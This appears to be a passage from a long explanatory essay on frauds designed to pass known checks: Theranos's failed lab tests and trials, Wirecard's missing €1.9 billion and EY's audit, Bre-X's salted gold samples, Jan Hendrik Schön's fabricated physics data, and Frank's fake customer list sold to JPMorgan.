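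Cheung came to believe that about one in four of the checks failed. She and other employees raised their concerns with Holmes and Balwani, who dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device. In March 2014, Shultz wrote to New York State's health department under a false name to ask about the company's handling of proficiency tests, and an official replied that the practice he described was a form of cheating. Cheung complained to CMS in September 2015, and its inspectors arrived unannounced that month. Carreyrou, whose sources included Rosendorff, published his first article in mid-October. He reported that Theranos ran only a small fraction of its tests on its own device and that employees doubted the device's accuracy.

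FDA inspectors had visited in late summer. They concluded that the "nanotainer", the company's tiny collection tube, was a medical device that Theranos was using without clearance, and the company stopped using it for everything except the herpes test.

The CMS inspectors went further because they asked for the laboratory's own records. They found that 29% of quality checks on the company's devices fell outside Theranos's own limits. This is close to Cheung's estimate and about six times the rate expected from an accurate machine with limits of two standard deviations. The inspectors also found quality failures in tests on modified commercial machines, and concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

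Theranos hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to respond. He reviewed the records for 2014 and 2015 and concluded that the Edison had apparently not worked from the start. When he told Holmes, she blamed the way the laboratory had run its controls. The company told CMS that every result from an Edison might have affected a patient and voided them all. In July 2016 CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

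### The comparison with two other laboratories

In July 2015, before the scandal, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York made the comparison that Walgreens could have demanded in 2010. Joel Dudley, one of the study's leaders, had hoped to use Theranos's technology in his own research, according to BioPharma Dive. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd et al., 2016) reports that 60 healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona, each took 22 common tests at Theranos and at Quest and LabCorp, two large commercial laboratories that draw blood from a vein. The researchers did not need permission to enter a laboratory, because Theranos sold its tests in shops.

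The percentages below come from IndustryWeek's *Theranos Tests Less Reliable Than Standard Ones, Study Finds* (2016). Multiplying them by 22 gives the average number of abnormal results per volunteer from one set of tests.

| Laboratory | Results outside the normal range | Abnormal results per set of 22 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos | 12.2% | 2.7 |
| LabCorp | 8.3% | 1.8 |
| Quest | 7.5% | 1.7 |

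A healthy person therefore got about one more worrying result from Theranos than from the other two labs. Theranos also gave no result for 2.2% of samples, which almost never happened elsewhere. Its total cholesterol readings were 9.3% lower on average, according to Cardiovascular Business. At that rate, a patient with a true level of 210 would be told about 190, which is below the usual American threshold of 200. Theranos called the study "flawed and inaccurate".

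The study has limits. Each laboratory sets its own normal ranges, so some of the extra abnormal results may reflect stricter ranges rather than worse measurements. Nobody knew the volunteers' true values, and the significant variation between services on 15 of the 22 tests may include differences between Quest and LabCorp. Fortune (2016) noted the researchers' finding that Theranos results mostly agreed with those of the other laboratories. Only the cholesterol and other blood-fat results point clearly to a fault at Theranos. Kidd and colleagues also could not see which machine had produced each result, so they could not assess the Edison separately. On this evidence alone, Theranos looks like a mediocre laboratory. Employees and CMS inspectors supplied the evidence that its own device did not work, and investors' testimony showed what Holmes and Balwani had said about it.

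### Verdicts, appeals and clemency

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with defrauding both investors and patients, and the court tried them separately. In January 2022 a jury found Holmes guilty of conspiracy to defraud investors and of wire fraud against three investors who had bought shares in 2014. It acquitted her on four patient-related counts, one of conspiracy and three of wire fraud. It could not agree on three counts about investors who had bought in 2013, and the government had dropped another patient count during the trial. Later that year a different jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those involving patients. He had overseen the laboratory, and prosecutors had evidence linking him to inaccurate results and to advertisements. Holmes's acquittals are therefore better evidence about her own role than about the accuracy of the tests.

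Judge Edward Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million. Holmes and Balwani appealed, arguing that former employees had given expert opinions while testifying as ordinary witnesses. The Ninth Circuit agreed that some testimony from Das, Rosendorff and Pandori was expert opinion, but found the errors harmless because there was so much other evidence. It upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order in February 2025, and issued an amended opinion that December. *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* (Field, 2026) reported on 6 October that the Supreme Court had declined to hear Balwani's appeal.

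Davila cut Holmes's sentence to 123 months in March 2026 under a new guideline for defendants who did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026) reprints his reasoning. Although the loss was enormous, he held that hardship depends on each victim's finances, and nobody had identified an investor who suffered it. Everyone who bought shares in the two funding rounds had signed a statement that they could bear losing their whole investment.

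Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 and finish her sentence in February 2030, according to Faheid (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*. In 2025 she asked President Trump to commute her sentence. The Justice Department still listed the request as pending on 10 October 2026, according to OK! Magazine's *What Is Elizabeth Holmes Doing Now?* (2026). She was still in prison that November.

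## Wirecard: €1.9 billion that the auditor did not confirm with the banks

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in bank accounts in Asia. That claim was easier to check than Enron's hedges or Theranos's machines, because a bank knows what is in its accounts and routinely answers auditors' letters about them. Wirecard's auditor, EY, is one of the world's four largest accounting firms. It approved Wirecard's financial statements every year until the summer of 2020, when it refused to sign those for 2019, according to *Wirecard-Skandal*, a report by the German financial news service dpa-AFX.

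### Profits that stayed in Asia

When a customer pays an online shop by card, a licensed institution called an acquirer collects the money through the card network and passes it to the shop, minus a fee. Wirecard's own bank did this in Europe. Wirecard said that it had no licence outside the EU and therefore referred shops there to partner companies, which processed the payments and shared the fees with it. The three largest partners were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines, according to *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators.

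The partners seemed very profitable. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another of the four largest accounting firms, in October 2019 to examine the accusations. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) quotes figures from an internal spreadsheet for 2016 that the *Financial Times* had obtained. The three partners contributed €290 million, or 95% of Wirecard's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The largest partner contributed €173 million on €4.2 billion of payments, or about €4.10 per €100. By subtraction, the rest of Wirecard, including the other two partners, earned about €132 million on nearly €58 billion, or 23 cents per €100. KPMG cautioned that each subsidiary's share of the profit depended on how the group divided its costs, but that would hardly explain an eighteenfold difference.

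Very little of this profit reached Wirecard's own bank accounts. Wirecard had promised to cover its partners' losses when, for example, customers reversed their payments, and it said it left its earnings in Asia as security for this promise. A trustee, who holds money on behalf of others, supposedly kept these earnings in accounts in the trustee's name. In Wirecard's books for 2016 to 2018, KPMG found about €1 billion of payments into these trustee accounts and only €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. Bank statements existed only for the €85 million, about 8% of the total. Over the same period, Wirecard also gave unsecured credit lines of €250 million to the businesses that supposedly owed it large sums.

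### How an auditor confirms a bank balance

To confirm a balance, the auditor first chooses the accounts and finds the bank's address independently, because the client could supply a false one. The client signs a letter allowing the bank to answer. The auditor sends the request directly to the bank. The department that handles such requests replies to the auditor rather than the client, stating who owns each account, how much is in it, and whether anyone else has a claim on the money. The auditor compares the reply with the client's books. If the reply looks odd, the auditor calls the bank on a number that did not come from the client or from the reply.

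Every step keeps the client from handling the evidence. Auditors had good reason to be strict about this, because a forged bank letter had already helped hide the fraud at Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003.

Confirming a balance is harder when a trustee holds the account. The trustee is the bank's customer, so it must also give the bank permission to reply, and the auditor needs the trust agreement to see whose money it is. But a letter from the trustee cannot replace the bank's reply, because the client chose the trustee and the letter only repeats the claim the auditor is checking.

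For 2016 to 2018, KPMG could find only the trustee's letters to EY, which stated a single total for each Wirecard subsidiary and listed no payments. KPMG found no difference between the letters and Wirecard's books, but it was very unlikely to find one because Wirecard's accountants had entered whatever total the trustee confirmed each quarter.

After Wirecard collapsed, the *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had not asked OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money, for account information. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. In July 2020 Singapore prosecutors charged the trustee company's director with falsifying its letters. EY denies wrongdoing and has blamed a sophisticated global fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Wirecard’s Insolvency Manager Files Lawsuit Against EY in Germany*. That defence is much weaker for the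 years in which EY did not ask the bank, even though forgers can deceive a careful auditor.

### The accusations, 2015 to 2019

In April 2015 the *Financial Times* journalist Dan McCrum began a series called "House of Wirecard", which pointed to inconsistencies in the accounts and a gap between what Wirecard's payments business owed and what it was owed. Wirecard denied that anything was wrong and hired lawyers.

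In February 2016 an unknown firm called Zatarra Research published a report that accused Wirecard's managers of involvement in money laundering and illegal online gambling. Its anonymous authors, who later turned out to be the British short sellers Fraser Perring and Matthew Earl, had bet that the share price would fall. Wirecard's shares dropped sharply and then recovered. The German financial regulator, BaFin, looked into whether the authors had manipulated the market.

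The most damaging evidence came from inside the company. In 2018 employees in Singapore told Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer there, that members of the finance team were faking contracts. Gill brought in an outside law firm, whose early findings supported the employees, but senior managers took over the inquiry and Gill lost his job. He and his mother then contacted journalists and gave them internal documents. In September 2018, Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies.

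The *Financial Times*' first report on Singapore, published on 30 January 2019, described forged and backdated contracts. In April and May the paper reported that Wirecard depended on three obscure partners for most of its profit. On 15 October it published some of the internal documents, including a list of 34 customers whose payments supposedly ran through one partner. Reporters had tried to contact all 34 customers. Eight had closed before the period the list covered, and 15 said they had never heard of the partner.

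Wirecard replied that the names were only labels, each covering hundreds of real merchants. KPMG later checked the eight and found that seven may indeed have closed or stopped trading by 2017. Wirecard could not give KPMG the real names behind the labels for those years. For 2019 it supplied 33 company names, and KPMG found 32 of them in official registers. But a fraudster can copy a real company's name from a register, and the entry doesn't show that the company ever did business with Wirecard.

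### A ban on betting against the shares

On 18 February 2019, less than three weeks after the first Singapore report, BaFin banned investors for two months from opening or increasing net short positions in Wirecard. It had never done this for a single company. BaFin argued that swings in Wirecard's share price threatened confidence in the German market, and ESMA supported the ban in its required opinion. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint with Munich prosecutors against several short sellers and two *Financial Times* journalists, McCrum and Stefania Palma, for suspected market manipulation.

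BaFin had some grounds for suspecting short sellers. In 2008, after a shareholders' association attacked Wirecard's accounts, German prosecutors pursued two men who had bet against the shares without disclosing it. Short positions had also grown before some of the later reports. In February 2019, Munich prosecutors passed on a claim from Wirecard that traders were blackmailing it and preparing another attack.

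None of this helped BaFin decide whether the reports were true. A trader might bet against a company because he knows a false story is coming, or because he has noticed its accounts make no sense, and his trades would look much the same either way. Spreading information about a company is manipulation only if the information is false or misleading, or if people trade on it dishonestly. So BaFin needed to know whether Wirecard's accounts were right, and it had no direct way to find out.

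BaFin's mandate explains part of this. BaFin supervised Wirecard's bank but treated the parent company as a technology business and did not supervise it as a financial group. It was directly responsible for policing market manipulation. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), did the first check of listed companies' accounts. BaFin could ask FREP for an examination, and did so for Wirecard in February 2019. It could take over only in limited circumstances, such as when the company refused to cooperate or BaFin had substantial doubts about FREP's work.

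The ban ended in April 2019, and EY approved the 2018 accounts that month. Investors could reasonably read the ban as a sign that the authorities thought the critics were the problem. Later that year, Wirecard raised €1.4 billion through a bond and a deal arranged by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

### KPMG asks for the bank statements

KPMG had no legal power to force anyone to cooperate, but it applied a stricter standard than EY had. It asked for bank statements, the partners' contracts with shops, and the records of individual card payments. Some documents came months late or not at all. Wirecard told KPMG that there were no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with partners in 2016 and 2017. Four days before the report's date, EY supplied minutes for both years. KPMG reported the contradiction without resolving it, and it could not verify that the documents were authentic.

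In late 2019, while KPMG was investigating, the trustee in Singapore ended its relationship with Wirecard and, KPMG learned, stopped answering questions. Wirecard moved the accounts to an Asian law firm on the old trustee's recommendation. Wirecard provided no evidence that it had checked either trustee's reliability. The board resolution appointing the law firm was dated 20 February 2020, after the firm had taken over as trustee.

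The money had supposedly moved as well, to two banks in the Philippines. Copies of statements showed four accounts in the new trustee's name. Each had opened with a deposit of €1,000 and received a single large sum on 16 December 2019. None of the statements mentioned Wirecard. KPMG's staff visited the banks, and on 4 March 2020 an employee at one branch told them that the money was there for Wirecard. Later that month EY received letters, apparently from both banks, that named Wirecard companies as the owners. EY sent scans of the letters to KPMG.

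KPMG still would not treat the balances as confirmed. It wanted replies directly from the bank departments that handle confirmation requests, so that neither the trustee nor a friendly branch employee could choose who answered. Wirecard blamed the coronavirus for the delay.

KPMG also noticed that one bank's letters confirmed exactly €1,000 less in each account than the statements showed. KPMG was told that the bank had left out the opening deposits because they belonged to the trustee. This explanation fits the numbers, but a forger could also have invented it to cover a small mistake.

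Wirecard had also given KPMG more than 200 million records of card payments for December 2019. KPMG's totals from these records differed from the partners' statements by at most 0.017%, and at that stage KPMG saw no significant reason to doubt that the data were authentic. But in September 2026 the judge presiding over the Munich trial said there was no indication that the partner business had existed, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). If he is right, people had made up the records to match the statements. KPMG had planned a better test, which was to ask a sample of shops whether they had made the sales.

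In its report, dated 27 April 2020, KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. The next morning, Wirecard announced in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no "incriminating evidence" of forged accounts. This was true only because KPMG had not received the evidence that would have settled the question. Investors were not convinced, and the shares fell by as much as 22%, Smith reported for the financial news site Investing.com. On 3 May, Wirecard still maintained in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenues had passed the standard of an ordinary annual audit, and it listed the trustees' balance confirmations among its proof.

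### The banks answer

EY now wanted the same direct confirmation before it signed the 2019 accounts. In mid-June the two banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, told EY that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not their customer. On 18 June the company announced that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet. (Recent reports from the Munich trial put the missing sum at €1.7 billion.) The governor of the Philippine central bank said none of the money seemed to have entered the country's financial system.

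Markus Braun, who had run Wirecard since 2002, resigned the next day. On 22 June Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. The filing came nine days after the banks' reply and followed more than five years of argument about the company.

### What the official inquiries found

ESMA reviewed how BaFin and FREP had supervised Wirecard's accounts since 2015. The review left out short selling, so it did not reconsider the ban that ESMA itself had supported. ESMA found that both bodies had enough skilled staff. FREP happened to be examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts in 2015 and 2016, when the first accusations were appearing, but it did not pursue the accusations thoroughly. It then chose not to examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017. In 2019 BaFin and FREP did not extend their examination to the partner business until October, months after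 the newspaper's reports.

ESMA also found that BaFin and FREP disagreed about what each should do if a company might be committing fraud. The law required both to inform prosecutors of suspected crimes in a company's accounts, but both thought they needed strong evidence first. BaFin had, however, sent prosecutors a complaint about the journalists. Some employees on BaFin's market abuse team had also traded securities related to Wirecard, and BaFin did not know which shares its staff owned. ESMA's reviewers tried to judge decisions by what people knew at the time, which is difficult, although the newspaper's accusations were public and fairly specific.

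The German parliament, the Bundestag, set up a committee of inquiry, which reported in June 2021. The committee had appointed an audit expert, Martin Wambach, to review EY's work. He concluded that EY had not followed up signs of fraud and had relied on managers' oral assurances about important questions. The committee criticised EY and the short-selling ban, and faulted several authorities for readily treating Wirecard as somebody else's responsibility. Its members disagreed about how much to blame the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, whose ministry oversaw BaFin.

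Munich prosecutors dropped their investigation of the two journalists in September 2020, and BaFin's president lost his job in January 2021. Germany has since ended the division of work between BaFin and FREP and put BaFin in charge of all supervision of financial reporting, as ESMA (2024) noted in a follow-up review.

### Braun's defence and the Munich trial

Braun went on trial in Munich on 8 December 2022 with Oliver Bellenhaus, who had run Wirecard's business in Dubai, and the company's former chief accountant. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing revenue for years to obtain bank loans, and put the damage at €3 billion. Bellenhaus has largely confirmed the charges. *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (dpa-AFX, 2026) quotes him calling the company's figures "synthetic fictions". The former chief accountant denies taking part.

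Braun says that the partner business was real and that Bellenhaus and Jan Marsalek, another member of Wirecard's management board, diverted its profits without his knowledge. His lawyers estimate that up to €2 billion was stolen, according to AWP's *Gericht lehnt Aussetzung des Wirecard-Prozesses ab*, a Swiss news agency report. Braun also points out that he had put most of his fortune into Wirecard shares, which he says he wouldn't have done if he had known that the business was fake. But someone who owns that many shares also has a strong motive to keep the price up.

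Braun's account depends on the money having existed, but the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that he saw no sign of any embezzlement and that Braun's theory did not hold together. The evidence about what Braun personally knew is weaker. No document has yet proved his involvement beyond doubt, and the messages on his phone were gone when he handed it to prosecutors. Bellenhaus testified that nobody could have falsified the figures without Braun's active help, but his testimony could affect his own sentence.

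The trial was still going on in December 2026. The court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though the date could slip, according to dpa's *Wirecard*, a news agency report from 3 December. By then Braun had been in custody for almost six and a half years. He and his co-defendants could face up to 15 years in prison, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, an Austrian newspaper report.

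Marsalek fled in June 2020 and is in hiding in Russia, Kurier reports. In 2025 a London court sentenced six Bulgarians for spying for Russia in a ring that Marsalek had directed. Braun blames the theft on Marsalek, whom the trial court cannot question.

### Who pays for the failed audits

In April 2023 Germany's audit oversight body fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed companies. It also fined five individual auditors. The fines are tiny compared with what investors lost, and civil suits are a larger threat to EY.

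Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sued EY for €1.5 billion in Stuttgart in December 2023. Two years later Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave him access to confidential EY material, Heise's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2025) reported. He is suing on behalf of the insolvent estate, so there is little in it for shareholders. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice decided that deceived shareholders rank behind ordinary creditors, and the roughly €650 million in the estate will not cover even the creditors' claims, according to *Wirecard*, a summary by the German legal publisher Haufe.

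Suing EY is therefore the shareholders' main hope. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that they cannot pursue EY in the joint test case on false information to investors, because Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts. Shareholders can still sue EY individually. Their lawyers welcomed this in Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), since suits that had been on hold can now resume. But they acknowledged the court's remark that EY is liable only if it caused harm intentionally and in a way that offends good morals, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Radomsky, in *Dämpfer für Wirecard-Aktionäre* (*Süddeutsche Zeitung*), judged that this ruling and another within days of it had clearly reduced the shareholders' chances.

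## Bre-X, Jan Hendrik Schön and Frank: evidence fabricated to pass a known check

Wirecard's auditor expected letters confirming bank balances, so someone forged them. In the Bre-X, Schön and Frank cases, someone also knew what evidence the overseers would ask for and fabricated it. Someone added gold to rock samples from Bre-X's exploration site, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön made up graphs that agreed with theory, and the student-finance start-up Frank produced a fake customer list of the right length.

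### Bre-X: honest laboratories and salted rock

Bre-X Minerals, a small company in Calgary, began exploring for gold in 1993 at Busang, in the jungle of Indonesian Borneo. Its estimate of the gold there grew every year and reached about 71 million ounces in February 1997. The company suggested the total might be as high as 200 million. At its peak, Bre-X had a stock market value of about C$6 billion (US$4.4 billion). The Christian Science Monitor's *All That Glitters ... Bre-X Mystery Deepens* gave this figure as money that Bre-X had raised, but it fits the company's market value much better.

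An exploration company drills holes and pulls out cylinders of rock called cores. A laboratory crushes sections of core and measures the grade, the grams of gold per tonne of rock. Geologists assume that the rock between the holes resembles the rock in the cores. For example, a block of rock 1,000 metres long, 300 wide and 300 deep weighs about 243 million tonnes. At an average grade of 2.5 grams a tonne, it holds about 608 million grams of gold, or 19.5 million ounces.

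Investors relied on independent laboratories, which measured the samples correctly, and consultants calculated the size of the deposit from the laboratories' figures. But Bre-X's own people handled the samples between the drill and the laboratory, and somebody added gold to them on the way, which miners call salting.

Salting takes very little gold. A two-metre section of core six centimetres across weighs about 15 kilograms, so it needs less than 0.04 grams of added gold to show a grade of 2.5 grams a tonne. Salting 10,000 such samples would take about 12 ounces, worth under $5,000 at the time. The hard part was deciding how much to add to each bag, because the results had to vary as they would in a real deposit. Graham Farquharson, whose firm Strathcona Mineral Services later exposed the salting, said that, as far as the firm knew, its scale, duration and precision were without precedent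 in the history of mining.

Exploration companies normally saw each drill core in half lengthwise, send one half to the laboratory and keep the other, so that anyone who doubts the result can test the second half. Bre-X sent almost the whole core for crushing. It argued that the gold at Busang lay in scattered coarse grains, so a larger sample would be more representative.

The argument for not splitting cores has some basis. If a whole section of core contains ten grains of gold on average, chance makes the count vary by about 1/√10, or 32%. Half a section contains five grains on average, and the variation rises to 1/√5, or 45%. But these errors shrink when geologists average over thousands of samples, so Bre-X gained little accuracy and gave up the main way of checking its results. After the collapse, The Northern Miner's *One for the history books* listed unconventional practices, "such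 as not splitting cores", as a warning sign. Sending leftover crushed rock to a second laboratory would not have helped, because it contained the same added gold.

The Northern Miner's *Some new perspectives on Busang's red flags* noted that the professionals who worked on Bre-X's Busang project included specialists in sampling, assaying and "fatal-flaw audits", and asked whether it was credible that all of them had been negligent. The commentary also corrected Strathcona's claim that Bre-X's drilling records never mentioned visible gold, when in fact they mentioned it many times. If the rock contained almost no gold, those entries were false or mistaken too, and a specialist who compared the records with the laboratory results would have found that they supported each other.

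Early in 1997 the American mining company Freeport-McMoRan joined the project as a partner. Before committing to a mine, it drilled its own holes, starting with four "twins" about 1.5 metres from earlier Bre-X holes and in the same direction. The Northern Miner's *Bre-X's credibility undermined as suspicions mount* reported that these cores contained "insignificant" amounts of gold. On 19 March, Bre-X's exploration manager, Michael de Guzman, fell to his death from a helicopter while flying to the site, where Freeport's geologists wanted an explanation.

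That same day, Bre-X representatives met Farquharson and asked him whether the samples could have been tainted. He and his colleagues replied that this was "most unlikely" given how many there were, according to the Strathcona report as quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bre-X Collapses*. An experienced expert treated the scale of the evidence as a reason to trust it, although the salter needed less than 50 cents' worth of gold and some work for each extra false sample. He changed his mind quickly, and Strathcona was soon warning Bre-X's chairman of a "strong possibility" that invalid samples had inflated the estimate, according to SMEDG (1997), a group of Australian geologists.

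Strathcona then drilled six more twins. The Northern Miner's *Falsification and misrepresentation taint Bre-X* reported that Strathcona copied the earlier drilling and sampling procedures as closely as it could, but made two important changes. It guarded the samples against tampering and cut the cores in half with a diamond saw. It used Bre-X's own results to choose 175 samples and had three laboratories analyse them by two methods, one that melts the rock to extract the gold and one that dissolves the gold in cyanide.

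Strathcona's 175 samples contained only traces of gold. If each had even a 10% chance of containing a significant amount, and the samples were independent, the chance that none did would be 0.9^175, or about one in 100 million. Samples from the same hole tend to be rich or poor together, so the real chance was higher. But for the deposit to be genuine, the gold would have had to run out just beside Bre-X's hole in every place that Strathcona tested.

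In its May 1997 report, quoted in The Independent, Strathcona saw "virtually no possibility of an economic gold deposit" at Busang. Bre-X's shares lost 97% of their value. No court established who had salted the samples. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Bre-X Exec Denies Tampering With Gold* reported that John Felderhof, the chief geologist, denied taking part in any tampering or knowing of it. In 2007 an Ontario court acquitted him of insider trading and other securities charges. Canada has since required mining companies to publish technical reports that describe how they prepared, protected and verified their samples.

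### Jan Hendrik Schön: graphs that agreed with theory

Jan Hendrik Schön, a German physicist, joined Bell Labs in New Jersey in 1998. He reported that a strong electric field could make crystals of ordinary organic materials behave as transistors, lasers or superconductors, which carry current without resistance. In 2001 he reported transistors made from single molecules. *Nature* and *Science* published much of this work, and at his peak he co-authored a new paper about every eight days.

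Before a journal accepts a paper, its editors send the manuscript to a few specialists, who check whether the method is suitable, whether the data support the conclusions, and whether the results fit with what physicists already know. These referees see graphs and a description of the experiment, but normally not the device, the laboratory notebook or the raw measurements, so they have little to compare a graph with except theory and other published graphs.

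Schön knew the theory as well as the referees did, and he generated some of his curves from equations instead of measurements. When Bell Labs investigated him, he said he had wanted a more convincing picture of behaviour he had really observed. A graph made this way has the shape a referee expects, but it may fit too well, because real measurements scatter around the predicted line. The investigators treated unrealistic precision as evidence against him.

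Schön had about 20 co-authors, which might have reassured a referee, but nearly all of them depended on him for the data. Colleagues grew crystals and discussed the results, while he built the devices and took the important measurements almost entirely alone.

Other groups tried to repeat the experiments and failed. This should have counted against him, but the experiments were hard, and there was an innocent explanation. Schön applied a crucial insulating layer with a machine at his old university in Konstanz, and it seemed possible that no other machine worked as well. How much a failure should worry anyone depends on how often a true result would also fail. Suppose a physicist initially gives a result a 5% chance of being false, and a competent group would fail to repeat a true one 80% of the time. One failure then raises the 5% only to about 6%. Ten independent failures raise it to

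0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8^10) ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

Even ten failed replications would leave the result more likely true than false. Scientists also rarely publish failed attempts, so a group that failed could easily know of few other failures and conclude that it lacked Schön's skill.

Managers at Bell Labs heard about some problems with Schön's work in autumn 2001. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds That One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*, they attributed the problems to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. This was a reasonable first guess, because careless scientists are much more common than dishonest ones, but poor records also make it harder to tell whether a scientist is careless or dishonest.

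In spring 2002, physicists outside Bell Labs noticed that graphs of supposedly different experiments in Schön's papers had the same noise, the small random wiggles that come from instruments and their surroundings. *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (Durrani, 2002) described similarities between graphs in two *Science* papers and one *Nature* paper.

Suppose a graph has 20 points, and noise is equally likely to push each of them above or below the smooth curve. Two separate measurements would then share the same pattern of ups and downs about once in a million tries (2^20). They would match in the size of each deviation even more rarely. A single match might only mean that someone had sent a journal the wrong file, which was Schön's explanation, but that became less plausible as readers found more matches.

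In late May 2002, Bell Labs set up a committee of five scientists led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) explained in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* that they first had to work out what the allegations were, since some had circulated publicly and others reached them during the investigation. They settled on 24 allegations, covering 25 papers. Most concerned reused data, data too precise to be real, or results that contradicted known physics.

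The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. Times Higher Education reported that the committee called six others "worrying". The evidence in those six was not strong enough to show misconduct.

The committee could not test Schön's claims directly. He had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted nearly all his raw data files, reportedly because his computer lacked memory. No working devices remained, because he had damaged them, lost them in transit or thrown them away. Peter Weiss reported in *Science News* that the committee treated the failure to keep records as a violation of accepted scientific practice in itself. Using the published figures and the surviving files, the committee could show that the evidence in the papers was false, but not that Schön had never seen any of the effects.

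Bell Labs fired Schön in September 2002. The committee cleared all his co-authors of misconduct, and the journals retracted many of the papers. His university took away his doctorate in 2004, according to EBSCO's *Inquiry Reveals That Physicist Jan Hendrik Schön Faked His Research*.

### Frank: a count of customers who did not exist

Charlie Javice founded Frank in 2017 to help students fill in the FAFSA, the US government's application for college financial aid. Frank was not profitable, and when she tried to sell it in 2021, banks were interested in its customers. She told Capital One and JPMorgan Chase that Frank had about 4.25 million customers, and defined a customer as someone who had signed up with a first name, last name, email address and phone number.

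The figure in Charlie Javice's spreadsheet, 4,265,085, was actually the number of people who had visited Frank's public website, as Judge Alvin Hellerstein explained in a 2025 opinion reprinted in Frank on Fraud's *Headed To Jail. Judge Denies Charlie Javice's Bid to Overturn Fraud Conviction* (2025). Only about 300,000 people had accounts. Capital One saw the spreadsheet and withdrew in July, but JPMorgan went ahead. JPMorgan already had between 4 and 4.5 million customers in the student market, so the purchase appeared to double that number.

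On 1 August 2021 a JPMorgan executive emailed Javice a list of data fields, asked how many accounts had each one, and added, "Validate the integrity of each of the variables to the degree reasonable." Javice refused to hand over customers' details, citing their privacy. The two sides agreed that Acxiom, a marketing-data company, would examine the data and report to the bank.

The check became narrower. The bank's template for the report called for the number of unique accounts and the percentage that included each field. According to the criminal complaint from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *United States of America v. Charlie Javice* (2023), neither Frank nor the bank asked Acxiom to verify that the data were authentic or accurate. Acxiom only had to count the records and see how many fields were filled in. The bank also agreed to let codes replace the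 email and home addresses, two of the easiest details to test.

Javice and Olivier Amar, Frank's chief growth officer, first asked the company's chief engineer, Patrick Vovor, to generate an artificial customer list with the same statistical properties as the real one. Vovor said he did not want to do anything illegal. Javice assured him it was legal and said, "We don't want to end up in orange jumpsuits," but he still refused.

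Javice then hired a friend from college, the statistics professor Adam Kapelner, and told him that the records she gave him were a random sample from a database of about 4 million people. He used them to generate 4,265,085 artificial records, changing a name such as "Adam Kapelner" to "Jared Kaplan". His invoice for $13,300 described the work in detail. She asked him to replace it with one for $18,000 that had a single line for data analysis.

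On 5 August Acxiom reported that it had received 4,265,085 records and that every one had a first name, last name, email address and phone number. The count was correct and exactly matched Javice's earlier spreadsheet. That might have seemed odd for a company that claimed to be growing quickly, although an honest seller could also have used the same dated copy of the database for both. On 8 August JPMorgan signed a deal to buy Frank for $175 million.

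Javice and Amar also needed a list the bank could use after the sale. They paid $105,000 for the details of 4.5 million college students, or about 2.3 cents each. JPMorgan paid about $41 for each customer Frank claimed to have and about $580 for each one it actually had. About 2 million of the purchased records had no email address, so Javice bought more data to fill the gaps. When Kapelner warned her that one seller's email data were not very accurate, she replied, "I'm ok if not crazy accurate."

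The bank's marketing staff asked for the customer list in January 2022. Javice and Amar said that about a million customers were available for marketing, when the true number was closer to 140,000. After some delay they supplied the purchased lists and a recreated version of Kapelner's artificial one. In July the bank emailed the people it believed were Frank's customers. Only 28% of the messages arrived, compared with the usual 98%. The bank investigated and fired Javice and Amar that autumn.

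In March 2025 a jury convicted Javice and Amar of conspiracy, wire fraud, bank fraud and securities fraud. Hellerstein sentenced Javice to 85 months in prison that September. He ordered her to forfeit $22.4 million and, jointly with Amar, to pay $287.5 million in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison*. He also criticized the bank's checks, saying he was "punishing her conduct and not JPMorgan's stupidity", Fortune (2025) reported.

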